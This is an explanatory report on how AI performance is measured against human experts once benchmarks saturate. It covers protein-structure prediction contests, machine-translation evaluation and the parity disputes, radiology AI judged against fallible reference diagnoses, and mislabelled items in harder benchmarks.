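Predictions had improved greatly in 2022, when groups first applied AlphaFold's methods widely to complexes. The smaller gain in 2024 may partly reflect easier complexes. Antibodies bound to their targets remained especially difficult to predict, because the two proteins have not evolved together and their sequences therefore give few clues about where they touch. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classed more than 30% of the complexes as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right.

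Whether predictions for small molecules count as accurate depends on how much error is allowed. Researchers usually accept errors below 2.5 ångströms, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing what to make next would want 1 ångström. AlphaFold3 beat every group in the contest, but only about half of its predictions met the stricter limit. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were much worse, and giving groups the experimental structures did not help. Noise in the laboratory measurements also limits the binding scores.

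CASP (2026) describes a "performance plateau" in 2024 and says that, in response, the next contest, CASP17, would focus on areas where deep learning had not yet performed well: antibodies and other immune complexes, small molecules, RNA and DNA, and the range of shapes a molecule can take. The organisers kept single proteins only in a category for difficult cases, such as membrane proteins, very large proteins and those with few known relatives. They also stopped testing how well outside programs can judge the accuracy of single-protein models.

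Teams presented their CASP17 results in Rome at the end of November 2026. According to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first for single proteins and for several kinds of complex. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects the best of their structures. Rankings only compare groups with one another, so these results do not show whether predictions of single proteins have become more accurate since 2024. The change of targets will also complicate any comparison with 2024, because harder proteins could lower the average score even if the methods have improved.

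## How is machine translation judged once it rivals professional translators?

Almost every sentence has several valid translations, and no answer key can list them all, so researchers ask people to rate translations or mark the errors in them. People can rate the human reference translation in the same way, which makes it possible to show that a machine has beaten it. In 2024 at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, at least one system outscored each human reference that professionals checked for errors. On harder texts in 2026, a new human translation came first. The main limit on measurement is now that judges often disagree about which of two very good translations is better.

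### Four ways to score a translation

The oldest automatic scores count overlap with a reference translation. BLEU, the best known, counts how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. A similar score, chrF, counts sequences of characters instead.

Scoring translations by their overlap with a reference can penalize the better translation when the reference is mediocre. Suppose the German sentence is "Sie hat den Termin in letzter Minute abgesagt", and the reference is "She has cancelled the date in the last minute", which is clumsy and mistranslates "Termin" as "date" instead of "appointment". One system writes "She has cancelled the date in last minute", and another writes "She called off the appointment at the last minute". All eight of the first system's words appear in the reference, as do six of its seven pairs of adjacent words. Only five of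 the second system's nine words and two of its eight pairs appear there, so it scores much lower despite being the better translation. No translation can score higher than the reference, because the reference always gets full marks against itself.

Learned metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. They can recognise a good paraphrase, and some versions need no reference translation, but they make odd mistakes. In their paper on the Last Translation Benchmark, a collection of texts that machines translate badly, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) quote someone saying, apparently of a racehorse, that he was "travelling beautifully". In Google Translate's Czech version, he is going on a journey. That version got the lowest human rating of four translations, 70%, and the highest score from an automatic metric, 86%.

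People can also rate translations directly, usually from 0 to 100. This is quick, but two people may mean different things by 80. In the most detailed method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, name its type and grade its severity. A minor error typically adds 1 point and a major one adds 5, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores 7. Lower scores are better. WMT has lately used a cheaper compromise called Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which judges mark minor and major errors without naming their types, then rate the whole translation from 0 to 100.

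### The parity dispute of 2018

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers rated single sentences, and their ratings showed no significant difference. The team noted that parity does not mean a translation is free of errors, and that it does not automatically extend to other subjects or languages. A less obvious drawback of the definition is that a worse evaluation makes parity easier to reach, because inconsistent ratings make real differences harder to detect.

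Two groups repeated the comparison with different judges and conditions. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare Microsoft's output with the human translation. When the professionals judged how faithfully single sentences conveyed the original, they preferred the machine translation in 50% of cases and the human one in 41%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they judged the faithfulness of whole documents, they preferred the human translation in 52% of cases and the machine one in 37%. Some errors, such as translating the same name in two ways, are visible only in context. On fluency, the professionals preferred the human translation in both conditions.

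In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found that about half of the Chinese test text had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation was significantly better than the machine's, both in the new evaluation and in Microsoft's own ratings. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and distinguished human from machine output more clearly. The study had only five evaluators and covered only one language direction.

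Several members of both groups later combined their findings in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). They advised using professional translators as judges, showing them whole documents, and testing on texts in their original language. Kim (2025) qualified the argument about documents in *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*, which found that sentences very often depend on their context, but that this does not always affect how people rate a translation.

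### What error marking by professionals changed

The strongest evidence against early parity claims came from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). Professional translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) to mark errors in the output of leading systems from the 2020 WMT contest, for English to German and Chinese to English. They saw whole documents, and three of them checked each translation.

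The new ranking differed sharply from the contest's crowd-based one. In English to German, the three human versions averaged 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 error points per segment, while the best machine averaged 2.02. The third human version was a deliberate paraphrase of another translation. The crowd had ranked it last of ten entries, but the professionals ranked it ahead of every machine. In this case, parity appeared only because the crowd raters missed a large difference in quality.

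Most automatic metrics matched the professionals' ratings more closely than the crowd workers' ratings did. An automatic metric could therefore be a better measure of translation quality than an untrained person's rating, even though metrics are trained on ratings from people.

### How human references rank against systems

Freitag's comparison used systems from 2020. WMT has since had professionals mark errors in both its reference translations and the competing ones. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects the results for 2022 to 2024. Where the contest had two references, the table gives both ranks.

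| Year | Languages | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
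| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that human references are no longer the best translations available. The 2024 ranks support this for the references that WMT used, but each reference is one translator's work, not the best that people can do. The ranks also don't show which differences were statistically significant. The share of segments with errors is a poor guide to quality, since the reference with the lowest share ranked 8th and one with errors in 86% of its segments ranked 1st. Some groups of professionals probably marked errors more strictly than others.

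By 2025 many test texts had become too easy. The organisers, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), subtitled their findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Other researchers later selected the highest-rated translation of each paragraph in seven of that year's language pairs. These translations averaged 94.2 out of 100, and 98.9 for English to Chinese. Selecting the highest-rated translations inflates the averages, but judges probably could not have recognised much further improvement.

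For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned a new human evaluation in which judges see competing translations of the same text together. The texts included transcripts of recorded speech and social media posts with screenshots. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the published ratings for 44 entries in 16 language pairs. Human translation from scratch ranked first. A second human entry, in which people had corrected a machine's output, ranked 8th when every segment counted equally and 2nd when every document did.

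Ranking first does not prove that the human translators had a clear lead. Their entries covered only six of the 16 language pairs: English to German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese; Czech to German; and Chinese to Japanese. Each entry's average also came only from the segments that judges rated for it, so some entries may have had easier texts.

Kanojia and colleagues also compared their own entry with human translations of the same segments. Software had assembled the entry by choosing among the output of seven models.

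| Kind of text | Segments | Machine entry | Human from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 267 | 69.2 | 83.4 |
| Everything else | 1,096 | 80.2 | 83.8 |

On software texts, the human translators and the machine entry differed by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error of about 3 points either way. The wide gap on speech arose partly because the machine entry chose poorly among translations from different models. When it used a translation from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, it did about as well on speech as the contest's strongest systems, but when it used one from a smaller open model, it scored about 24 points below them. Based on the published figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro itself averaged about 79 on speech across all 16 language pairs, which would still leave the human translators some way ahead. Some of this lead may come from errors in the source text for speech, which was an automatic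 transcript. Judges compared the translations with the original video, so a system that relied on the transcript could lose points for those errors.

Kanojia and colleagues estimate that always using a leading model would have raised their average from 75.9 to 81.3. That 5.4-point gain is nearly as large as their overall 5.7-point gap to the human translators. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different segments, but it suggests that the best systems were close to human translation on the average text in this contest.

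### When the reference is worse than the translation

*REBEAL* tests whether metrics are reliable when references are bad. Kim and colleagues altered good references in seven ways, for example by adding typing errors, reversing the meaning or replacing "Vicente Siso's painting" with "Pablo Picasso's painting". They then scored the same translations against the original and altered references. A sound metric should give a translation a higher score against the original.

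Metrics passed most of these tests. The main exception was swapped names, where chrF gave a higher score with the altered reference in 98% of segments. Two strong learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, did so in 27% and 23%. Swapping names in the references changed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine systems under chrF, and up to 3 pairs under the two learned metrics.

chrF scores rose by 43 points on average, which looks like too much to come from the names alone. A wrong name in a reference should slightly reduce its overlap with an unchanged translation, and the rise was largest when the fewest names had changed. This suggests that the altered references resembled the tested translations in other ways, perhaps because the language model that swapped the names also reworded the sentences. If so, the learned metrics may be better at detecting wrong names than their test results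 suggest.

Kim and colleagues also tested references with natural errors. They took 288 German translations with no marked errors and scored them against a second human reference. The average chrF score was 59.9 when that reference also had no marked errors and 52.2 when it did. But a metric that does not use the reference also gave lower scores to the second group, so those sentences may have been harder to translate, and the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from the flawed references.

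Machine-made references introduce a different bias. In the 2026 contest, GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score against Kanojia and colleagues' references but came eighth in the human ratings. It had supplied 23% of those references, so part of its advantage probably came from being compared with its own translations. Scoring against the references still ranked 30 systems in almost the same order as human judges did, and the human reference did no better.

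Scoring translations without a reference does not remove the bias either. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that works this way. It gave corrected machine output an average rank of 1.3 and human translation from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The judge's developers suggested that it might be rewarding polish or penalising freer translations, and said that only human ratings could settle the question. Human raters ranked the translation from scratch first, which supports the idea that the judge penalises freer translations.

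### Can judges tell two very good translations apart?

Human ratings are the standard for all these comparisons, but human raters also disagree with one another. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) scored human judges and automatic metrics on the same scale, using seven test sets on which separate groups of people had rated the same translations. They treated one group's MQM scores as correct and measured how closely the other groups and the metrics agreed with them.

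In the 2020 English to German data, a second group of professionals scored 96.5 out of 100 for ranking the systems in the same order as the first group, while the metric BLEURT scored 86.8. Two years later, MetricX scored 94.9 and two groups of professionals scored 94.5 and 92.6. On a 2024 English to Spanish test, the metric CometKiwi scored 86.1, while a human group using the quicker ESA method scored 80.1.

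Agreement was much lower on individual passages. When two groups of MQM raters compared two translations of the same passage, they agreed on which was better, or that the two were equal, only 47% to 61% of the time. A metric that agrees with the first group more often than the second group does may be a better judge, or it may only have learned the first group's habits. Proietti and colleagues point to a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement after its developers tuned it to match particular raters.

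They therefore do not claim that metrics have reached human level. In one test, which had only 145 segments, BLEU did about as well as most of the human groups. They also found that a metric that measures only fluency and ignores the source text ranked systems as well as one human group. If ignoring the source does not make the rankings worse, the translations probably differ mainly in small matters of style.

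More skilled judges can detect some of the differences between systems that other ratings miss. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) re-examined eight systems that WMT's ESA ratings had sorted into only two statistically distinct groups, one containing seven systems. With their own annotators, the same ESA method separated six groups, and a more detailed method separated seven. Most of the gain therefore came from how they carried out the ratings, not from the new method, and they stress the need for skilled linguists. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that professionals mark errors better when they review existing markings in a second pass.

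Popov and colleagues found that different methods ranked systems inconsistently, so clearer separation between systems does not settle which is best. Systems had overtaken the human reference on their measures of accuracy, but accuracy is only one part of quality, so two judges can each be consistent and still prefer different translations if one cares most about faithfulness and the other about style.

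Some developers now use stronger models as judges. Cohere, an AI company, used GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate its system in *North Small Translate* (2026) because older learned metrics no longer tracked human ratings well. But a model that misunderstands a text when translating it may miss the same mistake when judging a translation of it.

### What machines still get wrong

The Last Translation Benchmark addresses this problem by telling the judge what to look for. One of its English sentences is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. The sentence's contributor supplied a correct translation and a rule that the word for "nurse" must not imply that the nurses are women. A language model checks each translation against the rule, which is much easier than noticing the error unaided.

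The benchmark's first release has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten systems failed it, and a second person checked that an expert translator could pass. On 911 selected texts, with the open model Gemma 4 checking translations against the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 43.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 34.4% and Google Translate 2.9%. These rates do not describe ordinary use, since contributors were looking for failures. The human translations passed 99.1%, but they had to pass the rules to be included.

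Zouhar and colleagues therefore had 22 other people rate a sample of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them. Without the rules, the human translations averaged 81.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 77.0. With the rules, the averages were 90.8 and 68.1, which widened the human lead from about 4 points to 23. The raters had apparently overlooked many errors or thought them unimportant. The rules may also have made them too strict, because each rule describes a mistake that systems tend to make and the human translator avoided. Automatic scoring did worse than the unaided raters, with a version of MetricX that uses no reference translation placing 26 of the 29 models above the human translations.

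In most of these failures, the language model could have translated the text correctly but missed the difficulty. Showing models the rules before they translated raised their average pass rate from 7.2% to 89.8%, while having them write their own rules first raised it only to 12.9%.

Critics of parity claims have the strongest case for languages with little training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, into Arabic as "Have you seen the rabbit?" Automatic scoring is also less reliable for such languages. When Kanojia and colleagues used metrics to choose the best of several translations into Kazakh, the chosen translation was in the wrong language, nearly always Russian, for 54 of 198 documents. The 2026 contest had no human entries for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, so its ratings cannot show whether machines match people in those languages.

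Literary translation is also unsettled, because none of the six kinds of text in that contest was literature. The Last Translation Benchmark includes some poetry, and every model tested failed to translate one classical Telugu verse into modern Telugu. But its texts average only 19 words, too short to test whether a system can keep a character's voice consistent through a novel.

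## Can an AI be shown to beat radiologists when radiologists supply the diagnosis?

A study that uses radiologists' readings as its reference can show that an AI agrees with them, but it can hardly show that the AI is better. Errors in a reference diagnosis are harder to find than errors in a reference translation, because a tumour that nobody noticed leaves the same record as no tumour. Biopsies and later diagnoses provide stronger evidence. Judged that way, AI systems have found more breast cancers than individual radiologists. In a large 2026 study, an AI also found more than pairs of radiologists did, although it recalled more women for further tests.

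### How researchers decide who is ill

Each way of making a reference diagnosis can miss something.

| Reference | How researchers obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report label | Software searches the written report for diseases | Findings the doctor saw no need to mention, or wording the software misreads |
| One reader | A radiologist labels the image | Anything that person overlooks |
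| Majority vote | Several readers label it separately | Subtle signs that only a minority notices |
| Adjudicated panel | Readers discuss their disagreements until they agree | Signs that all of them overlook |
| Biopsy | A pathologist examines tissue | Cancers that nobody suspected, and so nobody sampled |
| Follow-up | Researchers wait to see who receives a diagnosis | Slow cancers that stay hidden |

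Follow-up can also overcount cancers by including those that began after the scan. Researchers can combine these methods, or use statistical models to infer the correct diagnosis from those of several fallible readers.

Studies measure a reader's accuracy by sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the reader clears. They calculate both from the reference diagnoses, so errors in those diagnoses distort both.

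### An AI that finds what the panel missed

Suppose a panel of radiologists detects 70% of breast cancers and an AI detects 90%. Suppose also that both correctly clear 99% of healthy women, and that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. The panel's detection rate is realistic, since *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites rates of about 70% in the German screening programme, where two people read each mammogram.

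Researchers test the AI on 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer, and treat the panel's diagnoses as correct. The panel misses 30 of the cancers. The AI flags 27 of these, which the researchers count as false positives. The AI also flags 98 healthy women whom the panel cleared, so 27 of its 125 apparent false positives are real cancers. Miscounting those 27 cancers barely lowers the AI's measured specificity, because the panel cleared 9,831 women in all.

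The AI's measured sensitivity falls sharply because the panel wrongly diagnosed cancer in 99 healthy women. The AI correctly clears 98 of them, but the study counts those as missed cancers. The table shows the same calculation for groups in which cancer is more common.

| Women with cancer | Measured sensitivity (true value 90%) | Measured specificity (true value 99%) | Apparent false positives that are cancers |
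|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 98.7% | 22% |
| 10% | 80% | 96.1% | 75% |
| 50% | 89% | 78.3% | 96% |

When the disease is rare, the panel's false alarms cause most of the measurement error by lowering the AI's measured sensitivity. When it is common, most of the error comes from cancers the panel missed, which lower the AI's measured specificity. Researchers often add extra cancer cases to a test set to make it more informative, which makes the second problem worse. In practice the AI would probably share some of the panel's mistakes, since a faint tumour is hard for both to detect, and the error would then be smaller.

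### How often readers disagree

In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and some services get a third opinion only when the two disagree. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for three such services. The readers disagreed about whether to recall 2.7% to 3.9% of women and agreed to recall another 2.3% to 3.2%. They agreed about nearly everyone, but only because most mammograms look normal. Among women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, they disagreed about roughly half. At two of the three services, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, which probably reduced disagreement.

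Radiologists differ even more about breast density, which affects how hard a tumour is to see. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (Abbasian Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists sorted mammograms into the four standard density grades. They matched the reference grade, set by two breast radiologists, in 37%, 59% and 68% of cases.

The CheXNet study provides an indirect measure of how much radiologists agree on pneumonia in chest X-rays. It used the F1 score, which for two readers who flag equally many images is the share of each reader's flagged images that the other also flagged. The published averages imply an F1 of about 0.37 between pairs of radiologists, so if two of them each flagged 100 images, they would typically have 37 in common. The equivalent figure for the three mammography services is 0.58 to 0.70.

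### CheXNet and its labels

In 2017 Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that CheXNet detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". CheXNet had an F1 of 0.435, and the radiologists averaged 0.387. But the radiologists' average included their agreement with CheXNet itself, and without those comparisons it falls to the 0.37 above. So CheXNet agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with one another.

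A more accurate reader would produce this result because its answers would contain fewer random errors, but so would a model that had learned to give the most typical answer, including mistakes that many radiologists share. The study could not distinguish between these explanations. It also gave the radiologists and the model only a single frontal view and no patient history, although Rajpurkar and colleagues cite evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view.

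Critics concentrated on the training data, ChestX-ray14, which contains 112,120 X-rays with labels that software had extracted from radiology reports. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) checked the labels against the images and found that they did not accurately reflect what the X-rays showed. Some of the labels may have been more accurate than they appeared, since the doctor who wrote the report could have known the diagnosis from other tests.

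These labels were the reference in a second test, which covered 14 conditions, but not in the comparison with radiologists. The second test used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. CheXNet's best result was for emphysema, with an AUC of 0.937, up from a previous record of 0.829. Some of this improvement may have been spurious, because the test labels came from the same software as the training labels and CheXNet could have gained points by learning to reproduce the software's errors.

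### What changed when specialists talked it over

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a Google study, found that better labels can change the measured size of an improvement. It looked at diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade in five steps from none to proliferative. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately, then discussed each one they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. This process would not have caught a mistake that all three made independently.

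The discussions changed the majority grade for 113 images, making it more severe for 97 of them. The majority vote had missed 25 of the 210 images that the final consensus graded moderate or worse, and had classed 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy. A separate group of ophthalmologists made similar errors, most often because they overlooked microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels.

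Google's earlier model had shrunk each photograph to 299 pixels across, so a microaneurysm might fill one pixel or less. At 779 pixels across, it would fill about seven. Krause and colleagues tested how much the sharper images helped the model detect mild or worse disease. Its AUC rose by less than 0.01 when scored against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when scored against the consensus. Scoring against the majority vote hid most of the gain, probably because the model was now finding small signs that the specialists had missed at first.

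A weaker reference does not always make a gain look smaller, however. For moderate or worse disease, sharper images alone raised the AUC by 0.026 under the majority vote and 0.018 under the consensus. With all of the team's other improvements included, the gain was 0.034 under the majority vote and 0.044 under the consensus.

### Readers who help to write the answer key

Krause and colleagues also compared each specialist's original grades with the consensus. The specialists had detected 74% to 82% of the moderate or worse cases, three ophthalmologists from outside the panel had detected 75% to 76%, and the final model detected 97%. But the model wrongly flagged 7.7% of the other images, while each specialist wrongly flagged under 1%, so the team described its performance as on par with the specialists'.

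The specialists had an advantage in this comparison because they had helped decide the answers. Suppose three readers each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong, independently, and their majority vote is the reference. A panel member disagrees with the vote only when both colleagues take the opposite view, which happens in 9.0% of cases. An equally good reader from outside the panel disagrees with it in 12.2%. A machine would need a true error rate of about 6.6% to tie with panel members whose true error rate is 10%.

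Researchers can remove this advantage by scoring each reader only against the other readers' labels, as the CheXNet study did, or by having different people set the reference and take the test. Neither method helps with mistakes that radiologists share because of their training.

### Biopsy and follow-up

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) compared a Google system with radiologists, using biopsies and later examinations as the reference rather than a reading of the mammogram. A woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of the mammogram in the UK, or 27 months in the US, and as healthy only if a later examination found no cancer.

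These periods are long enough to include the next screening appointment. A shorter wait would have favoured the radiologists, because they decide who gets a biopsy. If a woman has no symptoms, her cancer is recorded only when a reader finds her mammogram suspicious, so a shorter wait would have left out many of the cancers that readers missed.

On 25,856 British women, the AI's specificity was 1.2 points higher than the first reader's. Its sensitivity was 2.7 points higher, but that difference could have been due to chance. The AI did not beat the standard British procedure, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third opinion settles disputes. In the United States, one radiologist reads each mammogram. On 3,097 American women, the AI's specificity was 5.7 points higher than the radiologist's, and its sensitivity was 9.4 points higher. In a separate test, the AI's AUC was 0.740,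 higher than that of each of six American radiologists, who averaged 0.625. These radiologists could consult patients' histories and earlier mammograms, which the AI could not, but not all of them had specialist training in breast imaging.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists three studies that report an AUC for both the AI and the radiologists. The AI's AUC was higher by 0.026 and 0.060 in two of them and lower by 0.100 in the third.

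Kelly and colleagues tested a newer version of Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 British women, again with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers and would have recalled 6.5% of the women, while the first reader detected 43.7% and recalled 5.5%. The AI also detected more of the invasive cancers than two readers with arbitration did, 54% against 46%, but it raised more false alarms, since the two readers with arbitration recalled only 4.0% of the women.

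Both sensitivities look low because the study counted cancers that nobody found at the time. Of the 2,001 cancers, screening detected 876. Another 336 were interval cancers, which appear between screenings, and 789 were found at the next screening. If the study had counted only the first group, the AI's sensitivity would have been 91.3%. But no AI could beat double reading by that measure, because the first group includes only cancers discovered as a result of the human readers' decision.

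In *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an analysis of 194,145 British screenings, how the AI compares with the first reader depends on which cancers are counted. The AI was behind on screen-detected cancers, flagging 85.9% where the first reader had flagged 90.8%. It was far ahead on interval cancers, flagging 31.7% where the first reader had flagged 7.2%. When both groups are counted, the two are about level, with a sensitivity of 78.0% for the AI and 78.6% for the first reader.

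### Was the cancer there to be seen?

Some interval cancers leave no trace on the earlier mammogram, and neither a radiologist nor an AI should be expected to find a tumour that had not begun to grow. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who looked back at the mammograms for 119 interval cancers found no abnormality in 69% of them. The figure was 41% of 46 in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which covers a newer, three-dimensional kind of mammogram.

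AI systems may nevertheless detect signs that people cannot see. A Norwegian study, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, examined 120 interval cancers that an AI had given its highest risk score. The AI had marked the correct location in 93 of them. In 37 of those 93, radiologists who knew where the cancer later appeared still judged the earlier mammogram normal.

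Some of these matches may be luck. Of the 68 correctly marked cancers that showed no sign or only a vague one, the AI marked the right place in both views of the breast in only 14. In the data from Kelly and colleagues, the AI did not mark the correct breast in 12% of the interval cancers credited to it. Performance also varies between products and patients. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that the tool located only 3 of 18 interval cancers in women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips.

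### A randomised trial

Studies of old mammograms can also count an AI's correct warning as a false positive. Nobody biopsied the women whom only the AI flagged, so a slow cancer in one of them could stay hidden throughout the follow-up period. A trial can avoid this error because doctors can act on the warning.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. According to Lund University, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore compared radiologists with and without AI support, and did not test an AI working alone.

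*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's main result, which was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The 12% reduction could be chance, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that AI support was not substantially worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

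The rise in sensitivity could partly reflect overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding more of these harmless cancers also raises it. If AI had found the same extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the reported increase.

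Screen-detected and interval cancers together total about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so the difference of 1.2 per 1,000 must consist mainly of cancers that doctors will find later in the other group, cancers they would never have found, or both.

Some evidence suggests that the AI group benefited. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel took as a sign of benefit. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). But some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm. Later screening rounds could help settle the question, because the other group's cancer total should catch up if AI mainly found cancers earlier.

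### What counted as truth in other recent comparisons

Abbasian Ardakani and colleagues compared three radiologists with four general-purpose models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using two kinds of reference. The reference for the decision to biopsy came from two breast radiologists' assessments. On ordinary mammograms, the three radiologists matched it in 85% to 90% of cases and the models in 64% to 71%. The reference for malignancy was a tissue examination or long follow-up. By that reference, the three radiologists were right in 64% to 83% of cases and the models in 65% to 72%.

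When radiologists no longer supplied the answers, they still clearly led the models by AUC, with 0.805 to 0.883 against 0.656 to 0.728. The best model reached 0.874 only when the researchers outlined the lesion for it, which they did not do for the radiologists. The gap in accuracy seems to have almost closed, but accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the probability at which a reader's estimate counts as a diagnosis of cancer.

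A CT scan can serve as the reference for checking whether a fracture was correctly diagnosed from an ordinary X-ray. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study that used CT this way, in which a radiologist detected 92% of fractures and the AI 82%. The radiologist also had higher specificity, 88% against 69%.

*Large-Scale Multi-Cancer Detection by Learning Segmentation from Reports* tested an AI and six radiologists on 637 CT scans, of which 505 showed tumours. It confirmed the cancers from radiology reports, clinical histories or pathology, so its reference diagnoses still depended partly on what doctors had noticed. If one of the 132 supposedly tumour-free scans contained an unrecorded tumour, finding it would lower a system's measured specificity by about 0.8 percentage points.

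General-purpose models are also improving quickly on difficult diagnoses. On *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a set of complex cases, GPT-5 got 30% right and board-certified radiologists 83%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, above the trainees' 45%. By 2026 the strongest models had nearly matched human experts on a new set of 200 cases, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident*. The new test's main score penalises wrong answers more than admissions of not knowing, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the models on this measure.

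## Does a harder test remove the ceiling?

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually replace it with a harder one. They write more difficult questions, or keep only those that current models get wrong. Scores fall, and models have room to improve again. But harder tests often contain more wrong reference answers than the tests they replace, so their ceilings can be lower. Checking every item can prevent this, but it gets slower and more expensive as the questions get harder.

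### Why selecting failures collects wrong labels

A model can fail a question because the answer key is wrong. If a test builder makes a harder test by keeping only the questions that a model fails, wrong keys can therefore make up a larger share of the new test, and this share tends to be higher when the model is better. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and the model fails all 30. If it answers 90% of the other 970 correctly, it fails 97 of them, and questions with wrong keys make up 24% of the new test. If it answers 99% of them correctly, it fails only about 10, and questions with wrong keys make up about three-quarters of the new test.

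*Hard or Mislabeled?*, by Haolin Guo of Meta, gives the general relation, in which "survivors" are the items that the builder keeps:

share wrong among survivors = (share wrong overall × share of wrong items that survive) ÷ share of all items that survive

Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's validation images, using the ReImageNet labels to identify wrong original labels and 103 public classifiers as filters. About 11.1% of all the images had a wrong original label, compared with 28% of the images that ResNet-50, an older model, got wrong. The 66 classifiers in Guo's main group, which had learned from ImageNet's labels, all failed on the same 1,892 images. Of those with a clear new label, 61% had a wrong original label.

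These figures imply that about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survived the strictest filter, compared with 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. The other wrongly labelled images were removed because at least one model predicted their incorrect label. Many of the correctly labelled survivors were also unsuitable for a hard test because they showed several objects, and the models may have named a different one from the label. Only 11% of the survivors were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model could name.

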